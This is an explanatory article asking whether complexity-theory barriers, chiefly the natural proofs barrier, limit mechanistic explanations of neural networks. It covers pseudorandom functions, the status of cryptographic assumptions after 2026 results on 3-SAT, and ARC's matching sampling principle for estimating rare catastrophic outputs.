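# Do barrier results from complexity theory limit mechanistic explanations of neural networks?

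## What is a barrier result, and what is a mechanistic explanation?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time or memory a task needs. Its best-known question, whether P equals NP, has been open since the early 1970s, and work on why it is so hard to settle has produced barrier results, which are theorems that a whole class of proof methods cannot settle a question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, try to explain what a trained neural network does from its weights and internal computation, where older approaches often looked only at inputs and outputs. The natural proofs barrier of Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich connects the two subjects because it concerns efficient tests for structure in functions, and a method for explaining networks looks much like such a test. If the resemblance is close enough, the barrier may limit what anyone can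 explain about these networks.

### Circuits, truth tables and networks

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Bits enter, AND, OR and NOT gates combine them, and one bit comes out. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. The truth table of a function on n bits lists the function's outputs on all 2^n possible inputs.

A small example is the eight-input circuit in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In the top half of the circuit, seven randomly chosen AND or OR gates combine the inputs in pairs until one bit is left, with NOT gates scattered at random along the wires. The bottom half is a copy of the top, except that AND and OR gates are swapped and an input wire has a NOT gate exactly when the matching wire in the top half has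 none. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves.

With two inputs instead of eight, the top half might be "x AND y" and the bottom half "(NOT x) OR (NOT y)". By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is the negation of the top, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR always outputs TRUE. The same holds for eight inputs. The truth table then has 256 rows, and a person who reads only the table learns that the output is always TRUE but not why. For larger inputs, the table can be too long to read. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so a function of such images has a truth table of about 10^236 rows.

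*P ?= NP* (Aaronson 2017), a survey of the field, gives the standard definitions of the main complexity classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps polynomial in the input length n (such as n^2 or n^3, but not 2^n). NP contains those where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" has one. "Does this circuit ever output FALSE?" is in NP, because any input that produces FALSE is a certificate for "yes". "Does this circuit always output TRUE?" is in coNP, because the same input is a certificate for "no". ARC's circuit also has a short certificate that it always outputs TRUE, which is the observation about De Morgan's laws. The standard conjecture is that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then for every proof format, some circuits always output TRUE but have no short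 proof of it in that format.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a different circuit for each length n. P/poly is the class of problems that can be solved this way with circuits whose sizes grow at most polynomially in n. Equivalently, it is the class of problems that a single polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it also receives an advice string, which has polynomial length and depends only on n. The advice can be a description of the circuit for that length. It need not be computable, so P/poly even contains some problems that no algorithm can solve. ARC also uses the term "advice string", written π, but its string belongs to one circuit or network and contains an explanation of it. This makes π more like an NP certificate than like advice in the P/poly sense.

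A trained network computes a Boolean function if its inputs are bits and its output is reduced to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the score for "cat" exceeds one half. Circuits can be converted into networks, and networks into circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, and *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) describes circuits of such gates as essentially neural networks. Many modern networks instead use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Krishnan and Mossel (2026) show in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* that two ReLU units make a threshold gate, because for a whole number z, ReLU(z+1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is −1 or less. A network on a digital computer can also be converted into a Boolean circuit,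 because its weights have finite precision and the chip does all its arithmetic with logic gates. The circuit's size is polynomial in the number of weights and their bits.

The finite precision matters. Krishnan and Mossel also give a function, a product of square roots of primes, that a narrow network of depth n+1 computes exactly, while any much shallower network needs more than polynomial width. But constant-depth threshold circuits of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits of the answer. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the infinitely many remaining digits, which no real network computes.

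A second caution is that statements about P/poly concern families of circuits as the number of inputs n grows, while a trained network is a single object with a fixed number of inputs. An asymptotic theorem therefore implies nothing directly about one network, but it can limit a method intended for larger and larger networks.

### Functions that look random

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. A pseudorandom function does the same for a truth table that is far too long to write down. It is a function F(k, x) with a secret key k, and cryptographers define its security through a game.

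A referee plays against a tester, which can be any efficient algorithm. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee draws a random key k and answers every query x with F(k, x). On tails, the referee answers each new query with fresh random bits and each repeated query with its earlier answer, which amounts to using a truly random function. The tester can base its queries on earlier answers, and at the end it guesses how the coin landed. Blind guessing wins half the time. F is pseudorandom if no efficient tester beats that rate by a margin of at least one over some polynomial.

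The definition is demanding. With 128-bit keys and 128-bit inputs, the family contains at most 2^128 of the 2^(2^128) possible Boolean functions. Every member has a very short description, its key, yet it must look like a function that typically has no description much shorter than its truth table.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because deciding whether some key fits a set of answers is an NP problem, so an efficient algorithm for NP problems could tell these functions from random ones. Researchers usually assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and Aaronson notes that this is enough to build pseudorandom functions. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed some that threshold circuits of constant depth can compute, assuming that factoring and a related number-theoretic problem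 are hard enough. Given the ReLU translation above, a fairly shallow neural network could compute one too.

### Lower bounds, hardness results and barriers

People say "complexity theory shows this is impossible" about three different kinds of theorem, and the implications for neural networks depend heavily on which kind they mean.

A lower bound is a proof that a task needs at least a certain amount of some resource. As a trivial example, a function that depends on all eight inputs of ARC's circuit needs at least seven two-input gates, and the top half of the circuit uses exactly seven. Strong lower bounds are rare, but a major one for the permanent was proved in 2026. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes Anthropic's proof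 that circuits built from addition and multiplication need size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0, to compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix. This bound grows faster than any polynomial and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, which is still far more than either bound.

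Hardness results rest on assumptions. They show that a task is at least as hard as another task that people already believe to be hard. The usual tool is a reduction, a method for turning any instance of the old problem into an instance of the new one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs FALSE is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all circuits. This is a worst-case result, so some circuits can still be easy, and ARC's circuit is one of them. Most hardness results allow many easy instances.

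A hardness result is only as reliable as its assumption, which may turn out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT asks whether some setting of n variables satisfies a list of simple constraints. Researchers derived many results from the hypothesis, including that finding the largest set of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The reductions used to derive results from the hypothesis are still correct, but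 they no longer show that the problems are hard. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

A barrier result is a theorem showing that certain proof techniques cannot solve a given problem. *Complexity Barriers as Independence* (Kolokolova, 2016) describes barriers as results that current techniques are, in a precise mathematical sense, insufficient for the main open problems. The oldest is relativization, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found in 1975. It concerns oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions of one fixed kind in a single step. Many classical proofs treat computation as a black box, so they still work if every machine gets access to the same oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which P and NP differ. A proof that works with every oracle would have to give the same answer for both,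 so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson added a third barrier to the two already known, relativization and natural proofs. Unlike the relativization barrier, the natural proofs barrier holds only if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist.

None of this means that P versus NP can't be resolved, and complexity theorists have overcome barriers before. An interactive proof lets a powerful prover convince a sceptical checker by answering its questions. In the 1980s Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle with which some coNP problems have no interactive proofs. Around 1990 Fortnow and three colleagues showed that without oracles all coNP problems have them, with a technique that uses the computation's internal structure. Kolokolova recommends reading barriers optimistically, as guides to where new methods might lie.

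"Barrier" also has a looser use. Krishnan and Mossel use it for a theorem showing that proving certain limits on ordinary, finite-precision networks would also resolve a long-standing open problem about threshold circuits. This suggests that such a proof will be difficult, but it does not rule out any method of proof.

### Two kinds of explanation

Most work in mechanistic interpretability aims at explanations that people can read. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by four requirements: an explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things really present in the network, trace the causal steps from input to output, and be falsifiable. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, because a different algorithm could produce the same ones. A standard example is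 a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in an image network, in which a neuron that responds to curves feeds a later curve detector and the weights between them show how. This work depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. The paper states that assumption openly and leaves it for others to prove or refute.

ARC does not make that assumption. It wants a mathematical object, rather than a description in natural language, that an algorithm can use to estimate how the network behaves, and no person has to understand it. ARC starts by presuming that there is no structure, then revises the estimate as someone or something points structure out. For the eight-input circuit, the first guess is that the output is TRUE half the time. Noticing that the last gate is an OR raises this to three quarters, and noticing that the bottom half negates the top raises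 it to certainty. In this case the final explanation is also a proof, but ARC does not require one in general and considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. For real networks, it hopes to find explanations automatically by fitting the explanations' free parameters with gradient descent, which is also how the network is trained.

### The worry

Researchers in both programmes look for structure, and cryptography depends on structure that no efficient algorithm can find. *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* explains the complexity-theoretic half of the problem in two steps.

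According to this 2012 paper, almost all known proofs that some function has no small circuits also yield an efficient algorithm that separates many hard functions from all the easy ones, and any such algorithm would break cryptographic tools that most researchers believe to be secure. The following extension to neural networks is a reconstruction, and no published work appears to carry it through in full. A network that computes a pseudorandom function is highly structured, since a short key fixes its entire behaviour. A method that efficiently found the structure in every network that has some, and found none in random functions, could tell pseudorandom functions from random ones and so win the game between tester and referee. If pseudorandom functions exist, then no such method does. ARC concedes something similar about its own programme, saying that for a circuit computing a cryptographic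 hash function, it would not expect to do better than to treat the output as random. The weak point of the argument is that the tester sees only answers to its queries, whereas a researcher explaining a network has the weights, which contain the key if the network computes a pseudorandom function.

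## What does the natural proofs barrier show?

The barrier applies to one style of proof that a function has no small circuits. Such a proof picks out a property of truth tables, shows that no function with small circuits has it, and then shows that the function of interest does. In *Natural Proofs* (1999, first presented in 1994), Razborov and Rudich reviewed the lower bounds then known for general circuits and found, in every case, a version of the property that was fairly easy to test for and common among random functions. They then proved that no such property can work against P/poly if sufficiently strong pseudorandom generators exist.

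### Three conditions on a property

A property here is just a set C of Boolean functions, with some members for each number of inputs n. Write N = 2^n for the length of the truth table. A natural property against P/poly meets three conditions:

- Constructivity: given the whole truth table of a function, an algorithm can decide whether the function is in C in time polynomial in N, which means time 2^O(n).
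- Largeness: a random function on n bits is in C with probability at least 1/N^c, for some constant c.
- Usefulness: every function in C is hard, in the sense that for any polynomial, once n is large enough, no function in C has a circuit of that size.

Strictly, Razborov and Rudich require only that some subset of C be efficiently testable and common. The barrier can therefore apply to a proof even if nobody can efficiently test the property it uses.

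The constructivity condition allows time exponential in n, even though the subject is computations polynomial in n. Razborov and Rudich admit that this looks mysterious. They justify the condition empirically, by observing that nearly all the properties that come up in combinatorics satisfy it and that the known lower-bound proofs use only properties that do. They have no theorem to explain why this is so.

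For largeness they do have one. Many lower bounds on formulas (circuits in which each gate's output is used only once) come from a measure μ that is at most 1 on single variables and their negations and obeys μ(f AND g) ≤ μ(f) + μ(g), and likewise for OR. Suppose μ(f) = t for a single function f. Pick any function g and write

f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

This identity holds because the left half gives f where g is 1, and the right half gives f where g is 0. If g is chosen uniformly at random, each of the four pieces g, NOT (g XOR f), NOT g and g XOR f is a uniformly random function. If more than three quarters of all functions had a measure below t/4, then for some g all four pieces would fall below t/4, and μ(f) would be less than t. So at least a quarter of all functions have a measure of t/4 or more. Using such a measure to prove that one function is hard therefore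 also proves that a large share of all functions are nearly as hard.

### The parity proof meets all three

AC0 is the class of functions with polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, is not in AC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved this in the early 1980s, and Miklós Ajtai proved it independently. Andrew Yao and Johan Håstad later proved stronger lower bounds on the size of constant-depth circuits for parity.

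The argument fixes most of the inputs at random and leaves k free. An AND gate with many inputs will probably receive a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs will probably receive a 1, which makes these gates constant. Gates with few inputs may remain, but they depend on so few variables that the circuit can be rewritten with one fewer layer. Repeating this a constant number of times, then fixing a few more variables, makes the whole circuit constant while k inputs are still free. Parity never becomes constant while an input is free, because flipping that input flips the output.

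The proof therefore uses the property that, for a suitable k, no way of fixing n − k inputs makes the function constant. This property is useful against AC0, by the argument above, and it is also constructive. Each input is fixed to 0, fixed to 1 or left free, so there are fewer than 3^n cases, and checking each case means reading at most N rows. The whole check takes at most about 6^n steps, or roughly N^2.6.

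Largeness follows from a count. Take n = 20 and k = 6. There are 38,760 ways to choose the free inputs and 2^14 ways to fix the others, or about 635 million cases. In each case, a random function has 64 independent random values left, and the chance that all of them agree is 2^-63. Multiplying that chance by the number of cases shows that fewer than one random function in ten billion fails the test.

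This property does not threaten cryptography, because it is useful only against AC0. It accepts parity, which is in P/poly because a circuit of n − 1 XOR gates computes it. The property does show that no keyed function computable in AC0 can look random to a tester who reads its whole truth table.

Other proofs take more work to fit into the definition. Roman Smolensky showed that parity remains hard for constant-depth circuits with extra gates that count modulo 3. His proof uses the property that no low-degree polynomial over the three-element field approximates the function well. Razborov and Rudich did not know how to test a truth table for this property efficiently, but they found a condition on the rank of a matrix that gives the same lower bound and is easy to check. They also showed that for every function f, either f or f XOR parity meets the condition, so at least half of all functions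 do.

Lower bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, are the one family of exceptions among the strong lower bounds they discuss. The proofs use properties that are easy to test, but largeness has no clear meaning there because nobody has found a workable definition of a random monotone function.

### How a natural property breaks a generator

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that uses circuits of size polynomial in k to stretch a k-bit seed to 2k bits. Razborov and Rudich define the hardness of G as the smallest S for which some circuit of at most S gates can tell G's outputs from random strings with an advantage of at least 1/S. They assume that some such G has hardness at least 2^(k^ε), for some constant ε > 0.

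Suppose a natural property C against P/poly exists, and let n = k^(ε/2), rounded up. Then the seed length k is polynomial in n.

1. Build a keyed function from G, using a construction by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. Place the seed x at the root of a binary tree of depth n. If a node has the label z, give its left child the first k bits of G(z) and its right child the last k bits. To compute f_x(y), follow the bits of y from the root down to a leaf and output the first bit of the leaf's label.

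2. Computing f_x(y) takes n applications of G, so f_x has a circuit of size polynomial in n for every seed x. By usefulness, C contains none of these functions once n is large enough.

3. By largeness, C contains a random function with probability at least 2^-O(n). The test for C therefore accepts random truth tables at least that often and never accepts the table of any f_x. By constructivity, the test takes time 2^O(n). So C already gives a way to tell f_x from a random function, and what remains is to turn this into an attack on G.

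4. Change a random function into f_x gradually. At the start every leaf has its own random label, which gives a random function. Then go through the 2^n − 1 inner nodes from the bottom of the tree upwards. At each node, put a fresh random label on the node itself and use G to compute the labels of its two children, and from them everything below. After the last node, the root, only the root's label is random, and the function is f_x.

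5. The test's acceptance rate changes by at least 2^-O(n) over these fewer than 2^n steps, so at some step it changes by at least 2^-O(n). The only difference at that step is whether two sibling nodes carry 2k random bits or the output of G on a random seed. Given an unknown string of 2k bits, one can therefore put its halves on those two nodes, fix the other random labels to values that preserve the difference, compute the whole table and run the test.

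6. The result is a circuit of size 2^O(n) that attacks G with an advantage of 2^-O(n). Since n is about k^(ε/2), the hardness of G is at most 2^O(k^(ε/2)). For large k this is less than 2^(k^ε), which contradicts the assumption.

The attack reads all 2^n rows of the table and may take any time polynomial in 2^n. The usual definition of a pseudorandom function allows the tester far less time, only polynomial in the seed length k. Ordinary pseudorandomness would therefore not be enough for the theorem, so the theorem assumes hardness 2^(k^ε). The seed is then long enough, compared with n, that even an attack taking time exponential in n fails.

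For example, if ε = 1/2 and n = 20, the seed has 20^4 = 160,000 bits and the assumed hardness is 2^400. A test that runs in time N^5 takes 2^100 steps, which is infeasible in practice but still far too few to break the generator.

Razborov and Rudich extend the theorem to even slower tests, those that take time 2^(n^c) for any constant c, by setting n to a smaller power of k to offset the extra running time. Because they measure hardness against circuits, the theorem also covers tests that receive P/poly advice.

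The same argument works for smaller classes of circuits. If a class contains functions that a given kind of test cannot distinguish from random ones, no test of that kind can be both large and useful against the class. Naor and Reingold's functions extend the barrier to constant-depth threshold circuits, if factoring is hard enough.

Razborov and Rudich show, without any unproven assumption, that no natural proof can establish that the discrete logarithm problem needs circuits of size 2^(n^ε). The problem asks for the exponent a, given a prime p, a base g and the remainder of g^a modulo p. It is as hard on average as in the worst case, and a standard pseudorandom generator based on it is about as hard to break as the problem is to solve. If discrete logarithms need circuits of that size, this generator is strong enough for the theorem to apply, so no natural property can certify that they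 do. If they don't need such circuits, the bound is false and no correct proof of it exists.

### An example with twenty inputs

A truth table for n = 20 has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Each gate in a 1,000-gate circuit applies one of 16 two-input operations to two of 1,020 available signals (the 20 inputs and the 1,000 gate outputs), so specifying a gate takes just under 24 bits. At most about 2^24,000 functions therefore have such a circuit, and a random function has one with probability below 2^-1,000,000.

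So the property "has no circuit with 1,000 gates" is about as large and as useful as a property can be, but testing it by trying every circuit would take around 2^24,000 steps. A constructive test that runs in time N^3 would take 2^60 steps, or about 10^18, which a supercomputer can manage.

Suppose a keyed function with 128-bit keys has a 1,000-gate circuit for every key. The keys produce at most 2^128 tables. A natural property would have to reject all of these and still accept a fair share of random tables. Trying the keys one at a time could take 2^128 attempts, about 3 × 10^38, while testing for the property would distinguish these tables from random ones in 10^18 steps without finding the key.

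The counting argument proves that almost all functions are hard, but it gives no efficient way to confirm that a particular table belongs to a hard function. If the assumption about generators is true, no efficient test can confirm hardness for more than a negligible fraction of the hard functions. The theorem is asymptotic, so it does not rule out a fast test for the specific case of 20 inputs and 1,000 gates.

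### From detecting structure to copying a function

A natural property would break cryptography, and in 2016 Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova proved that it would also yield a learning algorithm. The algorithm can query an unknown function f on inputs of its choice. As long as f has a small circuit, the algorithm produces a circuit that agrees with f on nearly all inputs.

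The method uses a generator that Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed to turn hard functions into random-looking strings. The generator takes a seed and a long list of subsets of the seed's positions, any two of which overlap only slightly. It computes the i-th output bit by applying the function f to the seed bits in the i-th subset.

Carmosino and his colleagues run this generator on an easy function f, for which it is bound to fail. For a fixed seed, the output is the truth table of the function that maps i to the i-th output bit. A small circuit can compute this function by working out the i-th subset, picking the seed bits in it and applying f to them. The natural property therefore rejects every output of the generator but accepts many random tables of the same length, which breaks the generator.

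Nisan and Wigderson's security proof converts any break of the generator into a way of computing f. If the property can tell the output from random bits, then for some position i it helps to predict the i-th bit from the earlier ones. The i-th bit is f applied to some part of the seed. Once the rest of the seed is fixed, each earlier bit depends on only a few bits of that part, since the subsets overlap so little, and the learner can fill in small tables of the earlier bits by querying f. This gives a circuit that predicts the i-th bit slightly better than guessing. To reach nearly perfect agreement with f, the learner starts with a function that combines the values of f on many inputs, chosen so that even a weak prediction of the combination leads to a good approximation of f.

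The learner's speed depends on how useful the property is. If the property rejects all functions with circuits up to size 2^(cn) for some c > 0, learning takes polynomial time. If it rejects only those with polynomial-size circuits, learning takes time 2^(n^o(1)), which is still far below the 2^n needed to query every input. Natural properties are known to exist for some weaker circuit classes, so learners for those classes need no assumption. The matrix-rank property that Razborov and Rudich took from Smolensky's proof gives a learner for constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a prime. This learner runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2^((log n)^k) for some constant k.

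By this result, a test that only distinguishes structured functions from random ones would be enough to copy any function with a small circuit, even though such a test sounds much weaker than an explanation. But the learner never looks inside the original circuit, so even a perfect copy would not count as a mechanistic explanation.

### The assumption in December 2026

Everything above, apart from the unconditional cases, assumes that at least one generator has hardness 2^(k^ε) for some fixed ε > 0, however small. A one-way function with this kind of hardness would also suffice, because the standard conversion into a generator lengthens the seed only polynomially, which only makes ε smaller. Razborov and Rudich called the assumption quite plausible and gave the discrete logarithm generator as an example, estimating its hardness at about 2^(k^(1/3)).

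The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also seemed plausible until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes time (n+m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n) on a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m constraints, and the same bound holds for longer constraints of any fixed length. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same exponent for Anthropic's algorithm. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

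This seems to threaten pseudorandom generators, because a fast 3-SAT algorithm would distinguish their outputs from random strings. Suppose a generator turns a k-bit seed into a string of 2k bits. Whether some seed produces a given string can be written as a 3-SAT formula, with one variable for each seed bit and each gate of the generator's circuit. The formula is always satisfiable if the string came from the generator, but a random string makes it satisfiable with probability at most 2^-k.

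But the new algorithms are not fast enough for this. The exponent in their running time grows faster than any power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. If the generator's circuit has k^2 gates, the formula has about k^2 variables, and the algorithm takes much longer than trying all 2^k seeds. Even a logarithmic factor is too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new bounds no longer give subexponential time for problems whose natural encoding needs about n log n variables. In the best case for the attacker, the circuit has a constant times k gates and the attack takes 2^o(k) steps. For large k this is still more than 2^(k^0.99), so the generator could have hardness 2^(k^0.99), which is far more than the barrier requires.

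Attacking every generator in this way would require a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^o(1)). According to Computational Complexity, subexponential algorithms for all of NP would also require a 3-SAT algorithm this fast, and OpenAI's result does not come close to that speed. The refutation gives no new results even for Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem.

It does rule out some finer assumptions. The reduction above implies that no generator with linear-size circuits can have hardness 2^(ck) for a constant c > 0. Brunner and colleagues determine which satisfiability hypotheses survive. They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and which is weaker than ETH. In case this fails too, they describe a fallback they call positive power index, which is the closest counterpart to the barrier's assumption.

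| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0 (ETH) | False |
| Satisfiability for formulas of length L cannot be solved in time 2^(L/(log L)^c), for a given c < 1/2 | False |
| The same claim for a given c ≥ 1/2 | Open |
| Satisfiability cannot be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0 (Satisfiability Hypothesis) | Open |
| Satisfiability needs time 2^(L^c) for some c > 0 (positive power index) | Open |
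| Some generator has hardness 2^(k^ε) for some ε > 0 (the barrier's assumption) | Open |

If satisfiability had power index zero, every generator would fall to the attack above, and the barrier would lose its basis. But every generator could be easy to break even if satisfiability is very hard in the worst case, because a secure generator has to be hard to break on typical seeds.

The new algorithms pose no practical threat yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers the threshold, but still finds that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. These figures matter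 more for real ciphers than for the barrier. The barrier is asymptotic, so an attack that started to work only at 2^6000 variables could still refute its assumption.

The same comparison applies to attacks on particular cryptographic systems. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by AI, on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack roughly halves the number of bits of security but still takes exponential time, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Going from 2^b steps to 2^(b/2) matters a lot when choosing a key length, but for the barrier it changes only a constant in the exponent.

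On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies recommend moving to those standards, so the weak systems are probably older public-key ones, many of which depend on factoring or discrete logarithms.

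If so, the running time is what matters. An attack on discrete logarithms that took 2^(k^(1/5)) steps would be a major advance, but the discrete logarithm generator would still be strong enough for the theorem. An attack in time 2^(k^o(1)) would rule the generator out as a candidate, and a similar attack on factoring would remove the support for Naor and Reingold's shallow pseudorandom functions. "No immediate threat" is compatible with both possibilities, because an attack can have a very good asymptotic running time and still be too slow at the key sizes in use.

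Even the worse outcome would leave other candidates. Lattice problems, which ask for short or close vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are among the main ones. They have also come under attack. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes a separate announcement by Anthropic of an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind post-quantum cryptography. According to the joint statement, the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to that work. To refute the barrier's assumption, someone would have to break every candidate in time 2^(k^o(1)), including those that nobody has proposed yet, and no public result achieves that running time even for 3-SAT.

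Still, the case for the assumption has always been that many clever people tried to break these systems and failed. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. A system that survives attacks by the new models will deserve more trust than one that only people have attacked. But most candidates have had only months of such testing, so it is reasonable to be somewhat less sure of the assumption than researchers were in 2025.

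## What would an efficient explanation of a network have to achieve?

In the definition of a natural property, "efficient" means computable in time polynomial in the length of the truth table. People who want efficient explanations of neural networks may mean that every network should have a short explanation, that the explanation should be efficient to use or check, or that it should be efficient to find.

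A network could have an explanation that is short and easy to check but impractical to find. For example, if a 2,048-bit number is the product of two large primes, those factors are short and a laptop can check them instantly by multiplying them, but no publicly known method finds them in a practical amount of time. An argument that nobody can find explanations of networks would therefore not show that they don't exist.

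ARC drew a similar distinction in an early post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* ARC split its plan into formalising what an explanation is, finding explanations, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. It had some intuition for why the first and third steps should be possible. It had none for finding explanations, and called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

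### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more concrete target in *Competing with sampling*, by Eric Neyman and colleagues. Suppose a detector labels each output of a model 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The average label over random inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate it is to run the model on random inputs, but if catastrophes are rare, no sample of practical size will contain one.

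Structure can make this probability easier to estimate. Suppose the detector outputs 1 exactly when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a 1 is then 10^-18. Estimating it by sampling the detector's output would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator working from a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling at the same cost. Write M for an architecture and θ for its parameters, so that M_θ is one particular network. It takes two bit strings, a context c and an input x, and outputs a real number. The task is to estimate the average output over random x. ARC conjectures that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation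 π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the cost of running the network once.
- On average over random c, the squared error of G is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G is mechanistic.

Both bounds come from sampling. The time limit allows about 1/ε² runs of the network, and the mean of that many random samples has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs, and the typical error is 0.005 if the output is 0 or 1 about equally often.

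One estimator has to work for all networks of a given architecture. The explanation π can depend on the network's parameters θ but not on the context c or the tolerance ε, so a single π has to work for every tolerance and for most contexts.

ARC added the context c to close a loophole. In its first version of the principle, the network took only x, so π could contain the average output and G could copy it. With a random context, π would need to contain a separate answer for each value of c for G to copy. A 100-bit context has about 10^30 values, and a table that long exceeds the limit on π for any real network. But G doesn't have to be accurate for every c, because a context could encode an arbitrary program for the network to run, and no π fixed in advance could explain all programs. Anyone interested in a particular context can make it part of θ, and then π may depend on it.

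ARC limits the length of π for two reasons. It hopes to learn π alongside θ, so updating π should take no more computation than updating θ. It also thinks that any object's structure has a compact description, a belief related to its no-coincidence conjecture. The limit still allows an explanation to be as large and as unreadable as the network. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes π as a bit string with no prescribed format. In practice, it might contain something like a decomposition of a weight matrix.

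The small circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) shows the kind of information π could provide. On random inputs, an estimator that treats the two brackets as independent calculates an average output of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct value is 1/8, because the brackets share x2. If π includes this fact, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Some facts have no such reason behind them. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but only the first 10 affect its output, and the 1,024 rows of the truth table for those 10 inputs look like coin tosses. Then π should include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, and G should evaluate rows. If G has time for only 512 rows, it counts each remaining row as one half. Its expected squared error is then 1/8192, compared with 1/2048 for 512 random samples.

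That is only a fourfold improvement. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that matches sampling for every θ will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

### What "mechanistic" means

If G didn't have to be mechanistic, the principle would be trivial, because G could ignore π, run the network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the results. The conjecture is therefore difficult because G must be mechanistic, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

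ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a π that contains only a crude argument that the network's average output is 0. G runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic G must answer 100/2^n, because the 100 observed outputs add that much to the average and there is no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10^-29.

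If the network always outputs 1, this answer is almost as wrong as possible. The principle can still hold, because it requires only that some short π leads to a good estimate. ARC believes that a network that always outputs 1 has a short explanation of why, and G may answer 1 once it receives that explanation.

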